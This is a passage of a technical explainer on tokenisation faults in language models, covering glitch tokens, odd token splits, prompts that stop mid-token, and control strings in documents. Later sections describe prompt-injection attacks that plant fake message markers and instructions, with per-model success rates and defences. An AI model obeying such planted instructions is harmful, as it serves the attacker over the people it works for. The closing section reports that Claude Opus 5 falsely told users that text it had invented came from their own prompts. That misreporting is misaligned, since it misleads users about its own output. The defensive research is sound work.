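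### Repairs inside the model

Three earlier methods change the model itself. One of them, GlitchProber, corrects values in the model's inner layers. Zhang and colleagues found that glitch tokens produce unusual values there, with the largest differences in the later layers. GlitchProber picks out values that are almost always active, or almost always inactive, for normal tokens, and moves them towards their normal levels when a glitch token occurs.

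Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) developed GlitchEdit before GlitchPatch, as described in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. GlitchEdit acts earlier in the model, changing the glitch token's row in the vector table by mixing in the vectors of nearby normal tokens. It needs no further training. GlitchCleaner leaves the table unchanged and adds small trainable parts to some of the later layers. These parts amount to less than 0.1% of the model's size and switch on only when the input contains a known glitch token.

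Tang and colleagues compared all four methods on the same ten models:

| Method | Glitch tokens repaired | Average preparation time | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 2.2 hours | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 4.3 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 10.4 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% |

GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner had reported higher rates, 50.06% and 86.88%, but they used older models and only the repetition test, so the figures aren't directly comparable. GlitchCleaner's rate also needs some caution because its training data paired the glitch tokens, in the same repetition prompt, with the right answers. Fan and colleagues got similar rates for spelling and counting in Llama 2, but again after training on those tasks.

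Changes inside a model can also harm abilities unrelated to glitch tokens. In Fan and colleagues' tests, GlitchProber reduced one model's score on school mathematics problems from 40.71 to 11.22, although most other models lost little or nothing. Their simple version of GlitchProber also cut the speed of Llama 2 from 66 to 12 tokens per second, a far greater slowdown than the 9.2% in Tang and colleagues' comparison. The slowdown evidently depends a lot on the quality of the code.

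### How often glitch tokens occur in real text

A vocabulary lists each token once, however often it occurs in text. If 15% of the entries are glitch tokens, the share of glitch tokens in an invoice may be different.

Li and colleagues made an early estimate of how common glitch tokens are in three well-known datasets, for seven models including GPT-4 and Llama 2. On average, glitch tokens made up 3.39% of the tokens in Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, and 2.09% and 2.22% in two collections of shared ChatGPT conversations. The figures for individual models ranged from 0.94% to 6.68%.

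At two per cent, an ordinary page would contain several glitch tokens. Strings like SolidGoldMagikarp cause trouble because they are rare, so most of these tokens are probably punctuation and everyday fragments such as "doesn". About 82% of GPT-4's glitch tokens were symbols alone or letters mixed with symbols, such as a backslash attached to a word, and these are much more common in program code than in correspondence or invoices. The estimate therefore reflects the breadth of Li and colleagues' definition more than how often the models made mistakes.

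More recently, Tang and colleagues searched four standard sets of test questions for the glitch tokens of their ten models. On average, only 1.9% of the questions contained one. The share was 0.6% for school mathematics and 7.6% for programming. A question usually has dozens of tokens or more, so glitch tokens would make up a far smaller share of all tokens.

Most of these glitch tokens also made no difference to the answer. GlitchPatch had a replacement for at least one token in 489 cases, counting each model's attempt at a question separately. It corrected five wrong answers and made two right answers wrong, and the other 482 results stayed the same.

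In the three realistic tasks, by contrast, the original models failed at least once on 70.7% of the glitch tokens. Those tasks centre on the token, whereas a mathematics problem may mention it only in passing. Data extraction is closer to the realistic tasks. If "fortawesome" is a supplier's name, the model has to reproduce it, and understanding the rest of the invoice won't make up for getting the name wrong. A company would have to count the glitch tokens in its own records to find out how often this happens.

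### Reports about GPT-5 and GPT-6

Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in current commercial models, and cite online reports about GPT-5 and GPT-6. (They also cite one about Claude Opus 5, which concerns answers to text that nobody had sent.)

Finke's post on GPT-5 gives fairly good evidence. Finke asked the 7 August 2025 version to repeat "ауааԥсыра", which means "population" in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. GPT-5 replied with a word in Malayalam, a language of southern India, that apparently means "people". As with "ispiele", the model seems to have picked up part of the meaning without the spelling.

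Finke found candidates for these tests in the published weights of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. This works if the tested model uses the same vocabulary as GPT-OSS. OpenAI confirms that GPT-OSS's tokeniser is an extended version of the one for GPT-4o and o4-mini, and Finke reports that GPT-5 uses it too.

Finke then picked 50 Chinese tokens with unusually long vectors, many of them phrases from gambling and pornography websites, and asked several models four times each to translate them and name the language. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS recognised some of the tokens and failed on many others. Claude 4, which doesn't use OpenAI's tokeniser, always answered correctly, so the phrases weren't too obscure to translate. This is good evidence that GPT-5 has glitch tokens, but we can't tell from it how often they affect ordinary users, because Finke looked for the strangest entries.

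For GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite a bug report titled "ChatGPT 6 (High) infinite token repetition loop" from OpenAI's developer forum. The title describes a symptom but doesn't identify a glitch token, and endless repetition can have many other causes. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, lists several, including a wrong chat template, a program that feeds the model its own answer twice, and faulty stopping rules.

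Garbled output doesn't prove that a token is at fault either. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began producing sequences of words that made no sense. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), a bug had made the software running the model produce wrong results on certain processors. To blame GPT-6's loop on a glitch token, someone would have to find a string that repeatedly triggers it and show that the loop stops when the same string is split into different tokens.

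## The same text divided into different tokens

Splitting a string into different tokens can fix an error, as it did for ट能 and many glitch tokens, but models handled those strings badly to begin with. With ordinary text, one would expect a different split to cause errors, because models are trained almost entirely on standard tokenisations.

### Ordinary English in unusual pieces

Zheng and colleagues tested this on three open chat models with 20 sets of English test questions. They split the standard tokens into smaller ones at random in one version, and made every character a separate token in the other. The table shows how much of their usual scores the models kept.

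| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages somewhat overstate how well the models did, because 11 of the 20 tests are multiple choice and a guess is sometimes right. On COPA, which offers two answers to each question, OLMo 2's score fell from 93.8 to 60.2 when each character was its own token. That is 64% of its original score, but guessing would have scored 50.

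DROP, in which the model reads a paragraph and answers questions about it, is the test closest to data extraction. Qwen2.5 lost 0.8 of its 88.2 points with random splits and none with single characters. Llama 3.1 lost 0.6 of its 88.8 points with random splits and 5.0 with single characters. In general, scores fell less when the models wrote an answer than when they picked one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because models write in standard tokens, so a longer answer gives them more text in that form to build on.

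Dividing the text differently even improved accuracy on some tasks, which Zheng and colleagues had picked because they expected it to help. When the text was split into single characters, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters and from 68.6% to 82.9% at matching program code to a description. On ten-digit sums, it rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, so that each group stood for units, thousands, millions and so on.

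This tolerance seems to come from learning to answer questions. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, produced sentences such as "I aam glade tio hear" when their input was split into single characters. The problem largely disappeared after instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on requests and answers. Zheng and colleagues repeated this stage with a small Llama model and varied the training format. Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels worked about as well as a chat template. Without labels, the share of output words found in a list of common English words fell from 79% to 7%.

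They think both kinds of model recognise the words but take them for misspellings. When asked to repeat an oddly divided word and correct any typos, the base version of Llama 3.1 succeeded 90.8% of the time and the chat version 92.0%. But when the models had to tell such a word from a real misspelling, they were right only 48.2% and 55.8% of the time, which is close to chance. If so, a base model continues the text in what it takes to be the same bad spelling, while a chat model answers in good English.

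That is fine for general questions but less so for copying names. A model may mistake an unusual surname for a typo and "correct" it. The repetition test can't measure how often this happens, because the models were instructed to correct typos.

### Less tolerance in other languages

In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi ran a similar experiment with six tests in 27 languages. The table shows how much of their scores the models lost. MLQA, like DROP, consists of questions about a passage.

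| Model | Average loss, random division | Average loss, single characters | Loss on MLQA, random division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 23.8% | 41.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 11.4% | 16.1% | 12.0% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 9.9% | 20.9% | 14.7% |

Llama 3.1 lost about twice as much in Ghosh and Jyothi's tests as in Zheng and colleagues'. The comparison is rough, because the tests differ and the two studies define "random" differently. Zheng and colleagues only split standard tokens further, while Ghosh and Jyothi drew from all possible divisions of the text. The differences between languages within Ghosh and Jyothi's study are better evidence. On translated versions of the same science questions, Llama 3.1 still did fairly well in English as the tokens got smaller, but its scores in German, French and Portuguese fell sharply. Qwen3 handled French and Portuguese well but Basque, Dutch and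 Hungarian badly.

Some languages may be affected more partly because vocabularies contain fewer whole words for them. Models were more sensitive to how text was divided in languages where the standard tokenisation already uses many tokens per word. Longer sequences alone don't explain the losses, which largely remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only divisions within 5% of the standard length. But they could not separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of the amount of training text in each language. They also left nine languages, including Tamil and Bengali, out of the main comparison because Qwen3 already splits them almost into single characters.

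Ghosh and Jyothi recommend further training on many divisions of the same text. They trained Qwen3 on up to 30 divisions of each English science question, and its average score across languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with standard tokens and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random ones. Random tokens still lowered the score by about the same proportion (8.6%, compared with 8.5% before the training), so the model had not become more tolerant of unusual token boundaries.

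A company is most likely to encounter this problem through its own software. Besides programs that join token lists carelessly, Ghosh and Jyothi mention developers who remove tokens from a finished model's vocabulary or replace its tokeniser. Testing only in English could easily miss the damage.

### When the same characters have different tokens

Even standard tokenisation can give the same characters different tokens in different places. *Debugging code world models* (2026) describes this in models that predict what a program will do. When asked to split the text "a-.-.b" at the separator "-.", the model failed to find the separator. The separator is token 14863 by itself, but the longer text is split into tokens 64, 12, 12898, 13 and 65. In another task, the model reported finding a B with a space on each side in the text " BaB ", although the first B has no space after it and the second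 has none before it.

A system that splits records at a separator could drop or invent a field in the same way. The paper attributes the failure to the missing tokens. One could test this by rerunning the task with the separator as its own token inside the longer text.

Models also sometimes write a common word in unusual tokens. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) asked open models to replace bracketed words with other words, and analysed over 11,000 attempts. In some, the model returned the same word in different tokens. For example, "unbelievable" went in as token 66917 and came out as tokens 602, 8145 and 179086. The researchers call this a "phantom edit" and argue that the model mistakes the new tokens for a new word. Some cases may instead occur because a word straight after a bracket often has a different token from the same word after a space, so a model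 that merely removes the brackets also changes the token.

### Text that stops in the middle of a token

Models can often read unusual tokens but very rarely write them. This causes trouble when a program asks a model to continue a text that ends partway through a token.

*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the small model Llama 3.2 (1B). The prompt is "natural language processin", and the obvious next letter is g, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.002. The tokeniser always turns "processing" into a single token, so the tokens "process" and "in" were never followed by "g" in training, and the token "in" is evidence that the word is not "processing". The whole phrase has a probability of 4.77 × 10⁻⁸ in standard tokens and 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵ when a token boundary is forced before the g, about 30 million times less.

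*Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (Phan, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) uses a tiny artificial language to show that more training doesn't help. Its texts contain only the letters A and B, and its tokens are AA, A and B. The tokeniser always takes the longest token that fits. After a single A token, the next letter can only be B, because another A would have produced the token AA. A perfectly trained model that receives the prompt "A" will therefore always continue with B, however often A follows A in the texts.

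Code completion constantly runs into this problem because programmers often pause partway through a word. *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (Athiwaratkun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a function should return the three largest numbers in a list, and the programmer has typed "re". A person would expect "return". But the token "re" is hardly ever followed by "turn" in the model's training data, so the model treats "re" as the name of a new list and writes a different program around it.

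People can run into the same problem after typing a complete word. English tokens usually include the space before a word, so a prompt that ends with a whole word and no space after it normally ends at a token boundary. Chinese has no spaces between words, and in Xu and colleagues' samples 14–25% of word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokeniser. With six of the seven tokenisers, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks in code also fell inside a token.

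Xu and colleagues then asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them the start of the repetition, cut off at one of these places. The models continued correctly 60 to 96 percentage points less often than when the cut fell at a token boundary. One German sentence contained the word "Steinstufen" (stone steps). After "Stein", Qwen3 (32B) continued with "platten", which changed the steps to slabs. In a Chinese sentence, it left out the words for "a". Larger models did no better and sometimes did worse, perhaps because they have learned more thoroughly how their tokeniser usually divides text.

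### Backing up, or counting every possible token

The simplest remedy, token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model choose again, but only among tokens that start with the removed text. *The Art of Prompt Design*, a guide from the makers of Guidance, a tool for controlling model output, gives the example of a prompt that ends partway through a web link, after "http:". The model added a space, which made the link invalid. Token healing removes the colon and requires a token that starts with a colon, so the model can choose "://".

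Backing up one token isn't always enough, although Mistral's *Boundaries and Token Healing* says it completely solves the problem. Athiwaratkun and colleagues' method can back up several tokens and accepts shorter tokens that together spell the removed text. With prompts that stopped inside a word, it raised the share of Python programs that the model StarCoder completed correctly from 30.3% to 56.6%.

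A more thorough remedy works out the probability of each possible next byte. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, start from the fact that several token sequences can produce a text beginning with the prompt x. They consider every standard sequence t whose last token reaches or passes the end of the prompt, and add up the probabilities:

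> P(x) = sum of P(t) over all t that cover x

To find the probability of a particular next byte, they add up only the sequences that continue with that byte and divide by P(x).

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "Hello wor". OLMo 2 (1B) gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005 after the token "wor", but gives the whole token "world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello". Suppose that, after "Hello", "work" has a probability of 0.004, "wor" by itself has 0.001, and no other token fits the prompt. The three probabilities add up to 0.035, and "world" accounts for 0.030 of that, so the next letter is "l" with a probability of at least about 86%.

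The table shows how often Qwen3 (32B) continued correctly in Xu and colleagues' repetition task. The last column gives the results with Hayase and colleagues' version of the byte method.

| Text | Prompt stops inside a token | Prompt shortened to a token boundary | Inside a token, with token healing | Inside a token, with the byte method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 15.4% | 93.9% | 99.1% | 100% |
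| German | 16.4% | 89.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| Code | 5.1% | 88.5% | 94.1% | 100% |

In a harder test, Hayase and colleagues cut English documents at random places and had OLMo 2 predict the next character. The model was right 29.5% of the time without a remedy, 71.6% after backing up one token, 76.3% after two and 75.4% after four. The byte method reached 81.6%. They suspect that backing up too far lowers accuracy because the model may then write the removed text in non-standard tokens.

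When a program used the byte method only at the end of the prompt and then let the model continue in ordinary tokens, the method added less than one token's worth of computation per prompt on average. Generating a whole answer byte by byte is much slower. Both uses require the model's token probabilities, so customers of a commercial service mostly depend on the provider to install the method.

### Why chat mostly avoids the problem

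In a chat, a control token separates the user's message from the answer, so the answer starts at a clean boundary even if the message stops in the middle of a word. This and the training on questions and answers explain how chat models can do so well in Zheng and colleagues' tests, where they only had to read the odd tokens, while Xu and colleagues find such large losses in models that had to continue from them.

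Chat systems didn't get this protection automatically. Mistral's early chat format marked the turns with ordinary strings in brackets, so a closing bracket could have merged with the first word of the answer. Mistral prevented this by tokenising the user's message and the answer separately before joining them.

Code editors still face the problem. *Character Prefix Conditioning*, a January 2025 post by Jacob on the blog of the code editor Cursor, asked readers for an efficient solution. The problem also affects base models and programs that write the fixed parts of a form and let the model fill the gaps. Mistral points out that chat models are affected too if a program writes the beginning of their answer, a technique called prefilling.

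Prefilling the start of an answer is useful to companies that extract data, because it makes the model start in the right format. Ending the prefilled text with a space is risky, because the next word's usual token includes that space. Ending it partway through a number can be worse. Suppose all of a company's invoice numbers start with 40, and a program prefills those two digits. Under Llama 3.1's rule for digits, a two-digit token always ends a number, so a model that has learned this rule well may stop at 40 and drop the other five digits of 4071982. It may still get the number right if the invoice is in its prompt, but ending the prefilled text before the first digit is safer.

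### Cutting a long document into chunks

Programs often cut long documents into chunks and send each one to the model separately. If a cut splits the invoice number between 4071 and 982, neither chunk contains the whole number. Unlike in the similar prompt-boundary problem, the model is missing part of the text, and choosing better tokens can't restore it.

A cut can split a field without changing any tokens. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026), which describes a way to tokenise long prompts on several processors at once, lists places where a program can cut a text without changing its tokens. One of them is between a letter and the space after it. In our record, a cut after "Zoë" would therefore preserve the tokens but put the customer's first name in one chunk and the surname in the next. The model could then return two customers, or one with half a name.

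## Control strings inside ordinary data

A document such as a technical manual or a saved chat log can also contain a false boundary if it includes the written form of a control token, usually a short name in angle or square brackets. Most tokenisers search a text for these strings before they apply any merges, and replace each one with the ID of the real control token.

Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Depending on a setting, the string that opens the assistant's turn becomes either the single token 32001 or six ordinary tokens (529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958). Both sequences decode to the same characters, so you can't tell from a log of the text which one the model received. The title comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the problem to SQL injection, in which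 a database runs text from a web form as a command.

Control strings also appear in ordinary data. Land and Bartolo found that some control tokens that should have been completely untrained had apparently occurred in training. They suspect that program code and guides to language models contained these tokens written out as text, and that the tokenisers converted the text into actual control tokens.

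### Lost text and new messages

Suppose a chat log contains our record with an end-of-message string between the invoice number and the amount. If the tokeniser converts that string into a control token, the model receives a message that ends after 4071982, with €950 outside it, and may leave the amount blank. If the log continues with the string that opens a user's turn, followed by an old question, the model may answer the question instead of extracting the fields. The answer would then go into the company's records as if it came from the document.

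Carlini (2023), in *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›*, came across GPT-4 both dropping and inventing content. When a user's message contained the end-of-text string, the model behaved as if the string weren't there. When Carlini got GPT-4 to write the string itself, in a conversation about GPT-2's tokeniser, it went on to write about obesity. Carlini guesses that the chat software stopped only at the end-of-conversation token. In training, the end-of-text token had separated unrelated documents, so the model started a new document.

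Control strings can also crash the software that runs a model. Some control tokens reserve a place for an image or a video. According to GitLab's security notice *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), a plain text message that spelled out these tokens could crash vLLM, because the program looked for image data that didn't exist. Red Hat (2026) lists versions from 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0 as affected.

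A program can refuse text that contains control strings. OpenAI's tokeniser library does this by default, according to comments in a copy of its code hosted by GeneNetwork. But a refusal drops the whole document. In *Disallowed special token found*, a forum post about Sourcegraph's coding assistant, krzysztop asked how to use the assistant with course files about language models, which naturally contained control strings. The reply was that the assistant blocks them by design.

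### How nameless tokenisation works

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, propose a way to accept such documents without letting them produce control tokens. The idea is to let the chat template write control tokens but give message text no means of naming them. Their program works in three steps:

1. It makes a copy of the tokeniser and empties the table that links control strings to token numbers. The vocabulary and the merges stay the same.
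2. It fills in the chat template with a placeholder for each message. Any control string in the result must come from the template, so the program replaces it with the right token number.
3. It puts the messages back and tokenises everything between the control tokens with the copy from the first step.

If E(t) is the set of token numbers that the copy produces for a text t, and C is the set of control tokens, the method is meant to guarantee that

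> E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

In the chat log, the end-of-message string would reach the model as several ordinary tokens, and €950 would stay in the same message as the name. The model still receives every character. On test prompts without control strings, the method produced the same tokens as standard tokenisation.

Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes an earlier version of the idea, in which a control token has a number but no string. But the software that loads a tokeniser can undo this. Yang and colleagues tested Mistral's Ministral 3 with a published tokeniser that converted control strings into control tokens.

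They also checked 256 tokenisers from the most downloaded chat models on a public site, and all of them converted at least one control string in a user's message. Of these, 99.6% still did so with the usual function for applying a chat template, which Willison had hoped would prevent the conversion.

The usual remedy is the setting that gave six tokens in the Phi-3 example. With it switched on, 56.6% of the tokenisers were still vulnerable, because it covers only tokens that the developer has declared "special". Developers often don't declare the markers around a model's reasoning or the output of tools, the outside programs that a model can call. None of the tokenisers from Meta, Google or OpenAI had this gap, but 84.7% of Qwen's did. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) found the gap in 33 of 67 tokeniser configurations.

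To test their guarantee, Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 variations of control strings by changing capitalisation, inserting spaces or invisible characters, using wide letter forms and applying Unicode normalisation. Standard tokenisation produced a control token for 27.3% of them, or 5.1% with the usual setting, while nameless tokenisation produced none.

A simple filter that searched for the exact control strings also stopped every variation, which suggests that the dangerous variations still contained an intact control string. Normalisation, for example, leaves plain keyboard characters unchanged. So the 27.3% doesn't mean that tokenisers recognise badly misspelled markers. The advantage over a filter is in what happens to the text.

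### The cost of deleting or masking the strings

Yang and colleagues compared their method with three filters. One deletes control strings, one masks them with a placeholder, and one replaces their characters with wide lookalikes. They used five open models: Gemma 4 (31B), Llama 3.1 (8B), Ministral 3 (8B), Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-OSS-20B.

Each of 200 test items contained a block of text that included the model's own control strings. One block was an audit log with a saved conversation in which a user asked for the capital of Peru. The model had to copy the block exactly, name the first control string, count the control strings, or rewrite the block with each control string replaced by "REDACTED". The table shows the average share of correct answers.

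| Treatment of control strings | Copy | Name the first | Count | Redact | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard tokenisation) | 6.8% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Deleted | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Masked | 0.0% | 9.2% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| Replaced with lookalikes | 0.0% | 9.2% | 39.6% | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenisation | 74.0% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 41.6% | 59.9% |

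If a filter deletes the markers, the model can't copy or count them. A manual's instruction to end each message with a certain string would reach the model without the string, which is the part a reader most needs. Masking preserves the number and position of the markers, which is enough for redaction, and it did better than nameless tokenisation on that task.

Standard tokenisation also did badly, although nothing had been removed. If the model writes the real control token when copying a marker, its answer ends there and omits everything after the marker. Nameless tokenisation makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it, because it changes only the model's input.

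The test blocks were artificial and full of markers, so the scores measure the damage to such documents, not how common they are. On 296 ordinary tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, average accuracy was between 88.6% and 89.1% with every treatment, so a company that processes only invoices may never notice what its filter deletes.

Filters that developers borrow from web programming can damage ordinary text. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) studies Handlebars, a templating program that many developers use to write prompts. By default, Handlebars rewrites certain characters so that a web browser won't read them as code. This breaks up markers made with angle brackets but leaves those made with square brackets, colons or Markdown headings intact. It also rewrites every ampersand, so a supplier called "Lind & Berg" becomes "Lind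 &amp;amp; Berg" in the text the model receives.

An attempt to build something like nameless tokenisation can also drop content. Zhan and colleagues warn against bypassing the control-string table by calling the BPE program directly, because this also skips the steps that prepare text for it. When they tested this shortcut, it lost spaces at the start of a text, accents stored as separate code points, and all emoji. If a file stored the ë in Zoë as two code points, the model would receive "Zoe". The shortcut works on control strings, which contain only plain characters, so a developer who tests it on those alone won't see the fault. Zhan and colleagues' correct version removes only the table and left every token unchanged in 545 ordinary tool outputs.

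### Text that still looks like a marker

A model may treat text as a message boundary even when the tokeniser doesn't. To measure this, Yang and colleagues added an instruction to the ordinary tasks, asking the model to reply with a fixed code. They put different markers before the instruction and counted how often the code appeared in the answer.

| What came before the instruction | Standard tokenisation | Nameless tokenisation |
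|---|---|---|
| No marker | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Markers for a new user message | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Markers for a system message | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Markers for a tool's output (two models) | 33.1% | 7.4% |

For a false user message, the markers' appearance mattered far more than their token numbers. Misspelled markers, which never become control tokens, worked about as well as the real strings under nameless tokenisation. For a false system message, nameless tokenisation made matters worse because it kept the planted instruction inside the user's message, where models followed it more often than in a separate system message.

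These rates come from prompts with no warning to ignore instructions in the data. When Yang and colleagues added that warning, the token numbers mattered more for some models. The next table gives the rates for a false user message with the warning included.

| Model | Standard | Deleted | Masked | Lookalikes | Nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 8.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
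| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 98.3% | 45.3% | 23.6% | 54.1% | 50.0% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 99.0% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 27.4% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 45.9% | 66.6% | 59.1% | 51.7% | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.3% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

For Llama and Ministral, the warning stopped nearly all planted instructions without markers, but almost none with real control tokens. Nameless tokenisation helped considerably, and deleting or masking the strings helped more because it also removed the text that looked like a marker. None of these defences helped GPT-OSS. A company that never needs the markers may reasonably prefer to filter them out, but one that processes manuals or chat logs would lose part of its data.

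Zhan and colleagues found larger effects when the planted text was in a tool's output. They compared two versions of the same text, one with the markers as real control tokens and one with the markers split into ordinary tokens. Because splitting a marker adds tokens, they also split some ordinary words in the first version so that both had the same number. Llama 3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B followed the planted instruction 39 to 66 percentage points less often when the markers were in ordinary tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the difference was 8 points in one set of cases and close to zero in the other.

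Qwen3-8B apparently worked out from the text that a new message had begun. When Zhan and colleagues switched off its written reasoning, the 8-point difference grew to 50 points. They think models learn to treat a control token's vector as a sign of a new message because the token appears only at real boundaries in chat training. When they replaced the markers' vectors in Llama 3.1 with that of an unrelated control token, the model followed the instruction almost as often as before. When they instead used the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces, the rate fell from 98.2% to 58.4%.

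Preventing false control tokens removes one strong signal, but a model can still respond to the wording or to other text that resembles a boundary. When Zhan and colleagues searched systematically for substitutes, they restored most of the attack's success that the defence had removed.

Training a model to keep instructions and data apart can give stronger protection. Yang and colleagues tested a model trained with ASIDE, which represents the two differently inside the model. It followed at most 0.3% of the planted instructions with any marker, but its accuracy on normal tasks was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for a similar model without ASIDE.

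The guarantee also applies only to text that passes through the new program. It doesn't cover token numbers that a customer supplies directly, or prompts that another part of the system rebuilds with the old tokeniser. Some vocabularies also need extra work. Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, has five control tokens for tool use in its ordinary vocabulary, where BPE could produce them without the table, so Zhan and colleagues had to exclude them separately.

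### An end-of-text token from a missing byte

StarCoder2's tokeniser can produce a control token from a document that contains no control string. Land and Bartolo found that its vocabulary lacks the byte F1. The tokeniser replaces that byte with its end-of-text token, whereas other tokenisers with missing bytes may drop the character or use an unknown token.

The model would then receive an end-of-document signal in place of a character. It might treat the rest of the file as a new document and ignore everything before the signal. Land and Bartolo reported the substitution but didn't test how the model responds.

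Ordinary text will hardly ever trigger this fault. In valid UTF-8, the byte F1 occurs only in the encoding of code points from U+40000 to U+7FFFF, and Unicode hasn't assigned any characters in that range. Such a code point would appear only if someone inserted it on purpose or a data error created it.

Decoding the tokens and comparing the result with the original text reveals the problem, because the end-of-text string appears where the unassigned character was. A filter that searches for control strings won't catch it, and emptying the table of control strings might not prevent it. The comparison can't detect a control string that the tokeniser converted in the usual way, because that token decodes to exactly the text in the document.

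## Claude Opus 5 answering text that nobody had sent

In late July 2026, users of Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 5 found that it sometimes treated a short message as unfinished and wrote the rest itself. The messages contained no control strings. Most ended in a dash or a divider, such as a line of three hyphens.

In *What Claude Saw Below*, Nicholls (2026) describes typing "see the below" and a dash. Claude first replied that nothing had arrived. When Nicholls asked for another reply to the same message, Claude wrote a short, accurate biography of Nicholls's late father. Several hundred further attempts, some with a longer prompt, produced stories, poems, conversations between a user and an assistant, and a request to make a story about a duck "more mature and dark". One reply was a rejection letter from *The Lancet Psychiatry*, with a manuscript number, for a study Nicholls had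 never carried out.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) reports that Claude, when asked about these replies, consistently and falsely said the text had come from the user's own prompt. Nicholls had the same experience.

### Leaked prompts or invented ones

Some of the replies read like requests from strangers, so some users suspected that Claude was showing them other people's prompts. Hruss thought so too at first.

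An earlier bug had raised the same suspicion. When the blogger noperator (2026) asked Claude's research feature about the causes of the First World War, 5–10% of the titles it returned had unrelated text attached. One included a question about Hebrew calligraphy lessons in Sydney. Anthropic replied that the app was displaying internal instructions by mistake and that its staff had written the questions as examples, which means the model had not invented the text.

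The evidence is against a leak in the case of Opus 5, though nobody outside Anthropic can completely rule one out. The replies Nicholls got included personal details that Claude had saved from their earlier chats, which a stranger's prompt wouldn't contain. The supposed users also wrote like Claude, favouring words such as "load-bearing" and "genuinely". And the replies matched what the message promised. Hruss got a proof after "see the math proof below" and a story after "see the story below".

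### Three hyphens, 17 to 4,867 tokens

The most systematic tests come from *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, a 2026 post on the hobbyist blog Austin's Nerdy Things. The blogger sent 649 requests through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, and 720 directly to Anthropic's interface. The results should be read with caution because Claude Opus 5 itself ran the tests and drafted the analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the findings, and the blogger dropped two of them as a result. The raw responses are public, so others can check the counts.

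The Bedrock tests used no system prompt, the standing instructions that a company normally puts before a conversation. In one set of 72 requests, the whole message was a piece of punctuation or a very short text:

| Whole message | Average output tokens | Counted as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 | yes |
| ten hyphens | 1,399 | yes |
| `---` | 1,326 | yes |
| `___` | 666 | yes |
| `===` | 464 | yes |
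| `***` | 254 | yes |
| `<hr>`, `<hr/>`, a vertical bar, three dots, `1.` or `>` | 84–223 | no |
| `--` | 96 | no |
| `-` | 91 | no |
| `hi` | 34 | no |

After one or two hyphens, Claude correctly said that the message looked empty. After three, it often wrote an essay, a short story or a technical specification.

These averages come from only about five requests per message, and responses to ten identical requests containing just three hyphens ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens. The ranking of the triggers is therefore unreliable, and `***` may not be a trigger. The effect of three hyphens is much better established, because it also appeared on Anthropic's own interface.

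In another test, the message was the beginning of a settings block, like those at the top of a web page's source file, and ended with the line "layout: post". Some replies began with "_id", "_title" or "_categories". Claude had turned the user's last word into the names of further settings, such as "post_id". Text from another user's prompt would hardly ever fit that word so well.

Austin's Nerdy Things also takes this result as proof that the chat template wasn't at fault, which goes too far. If a template left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model would probably continue the user's text in this way. But a missing marker should affect all kinds of messages, and Claude didn't continue all of them. When the message was "The quick brown fo", Claude replied in all 12 runs that the message seemed to be cut off. When the text broke off inside a settings block, at "title: The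 Carto", Claude continued the block.

### What the system prompt changed

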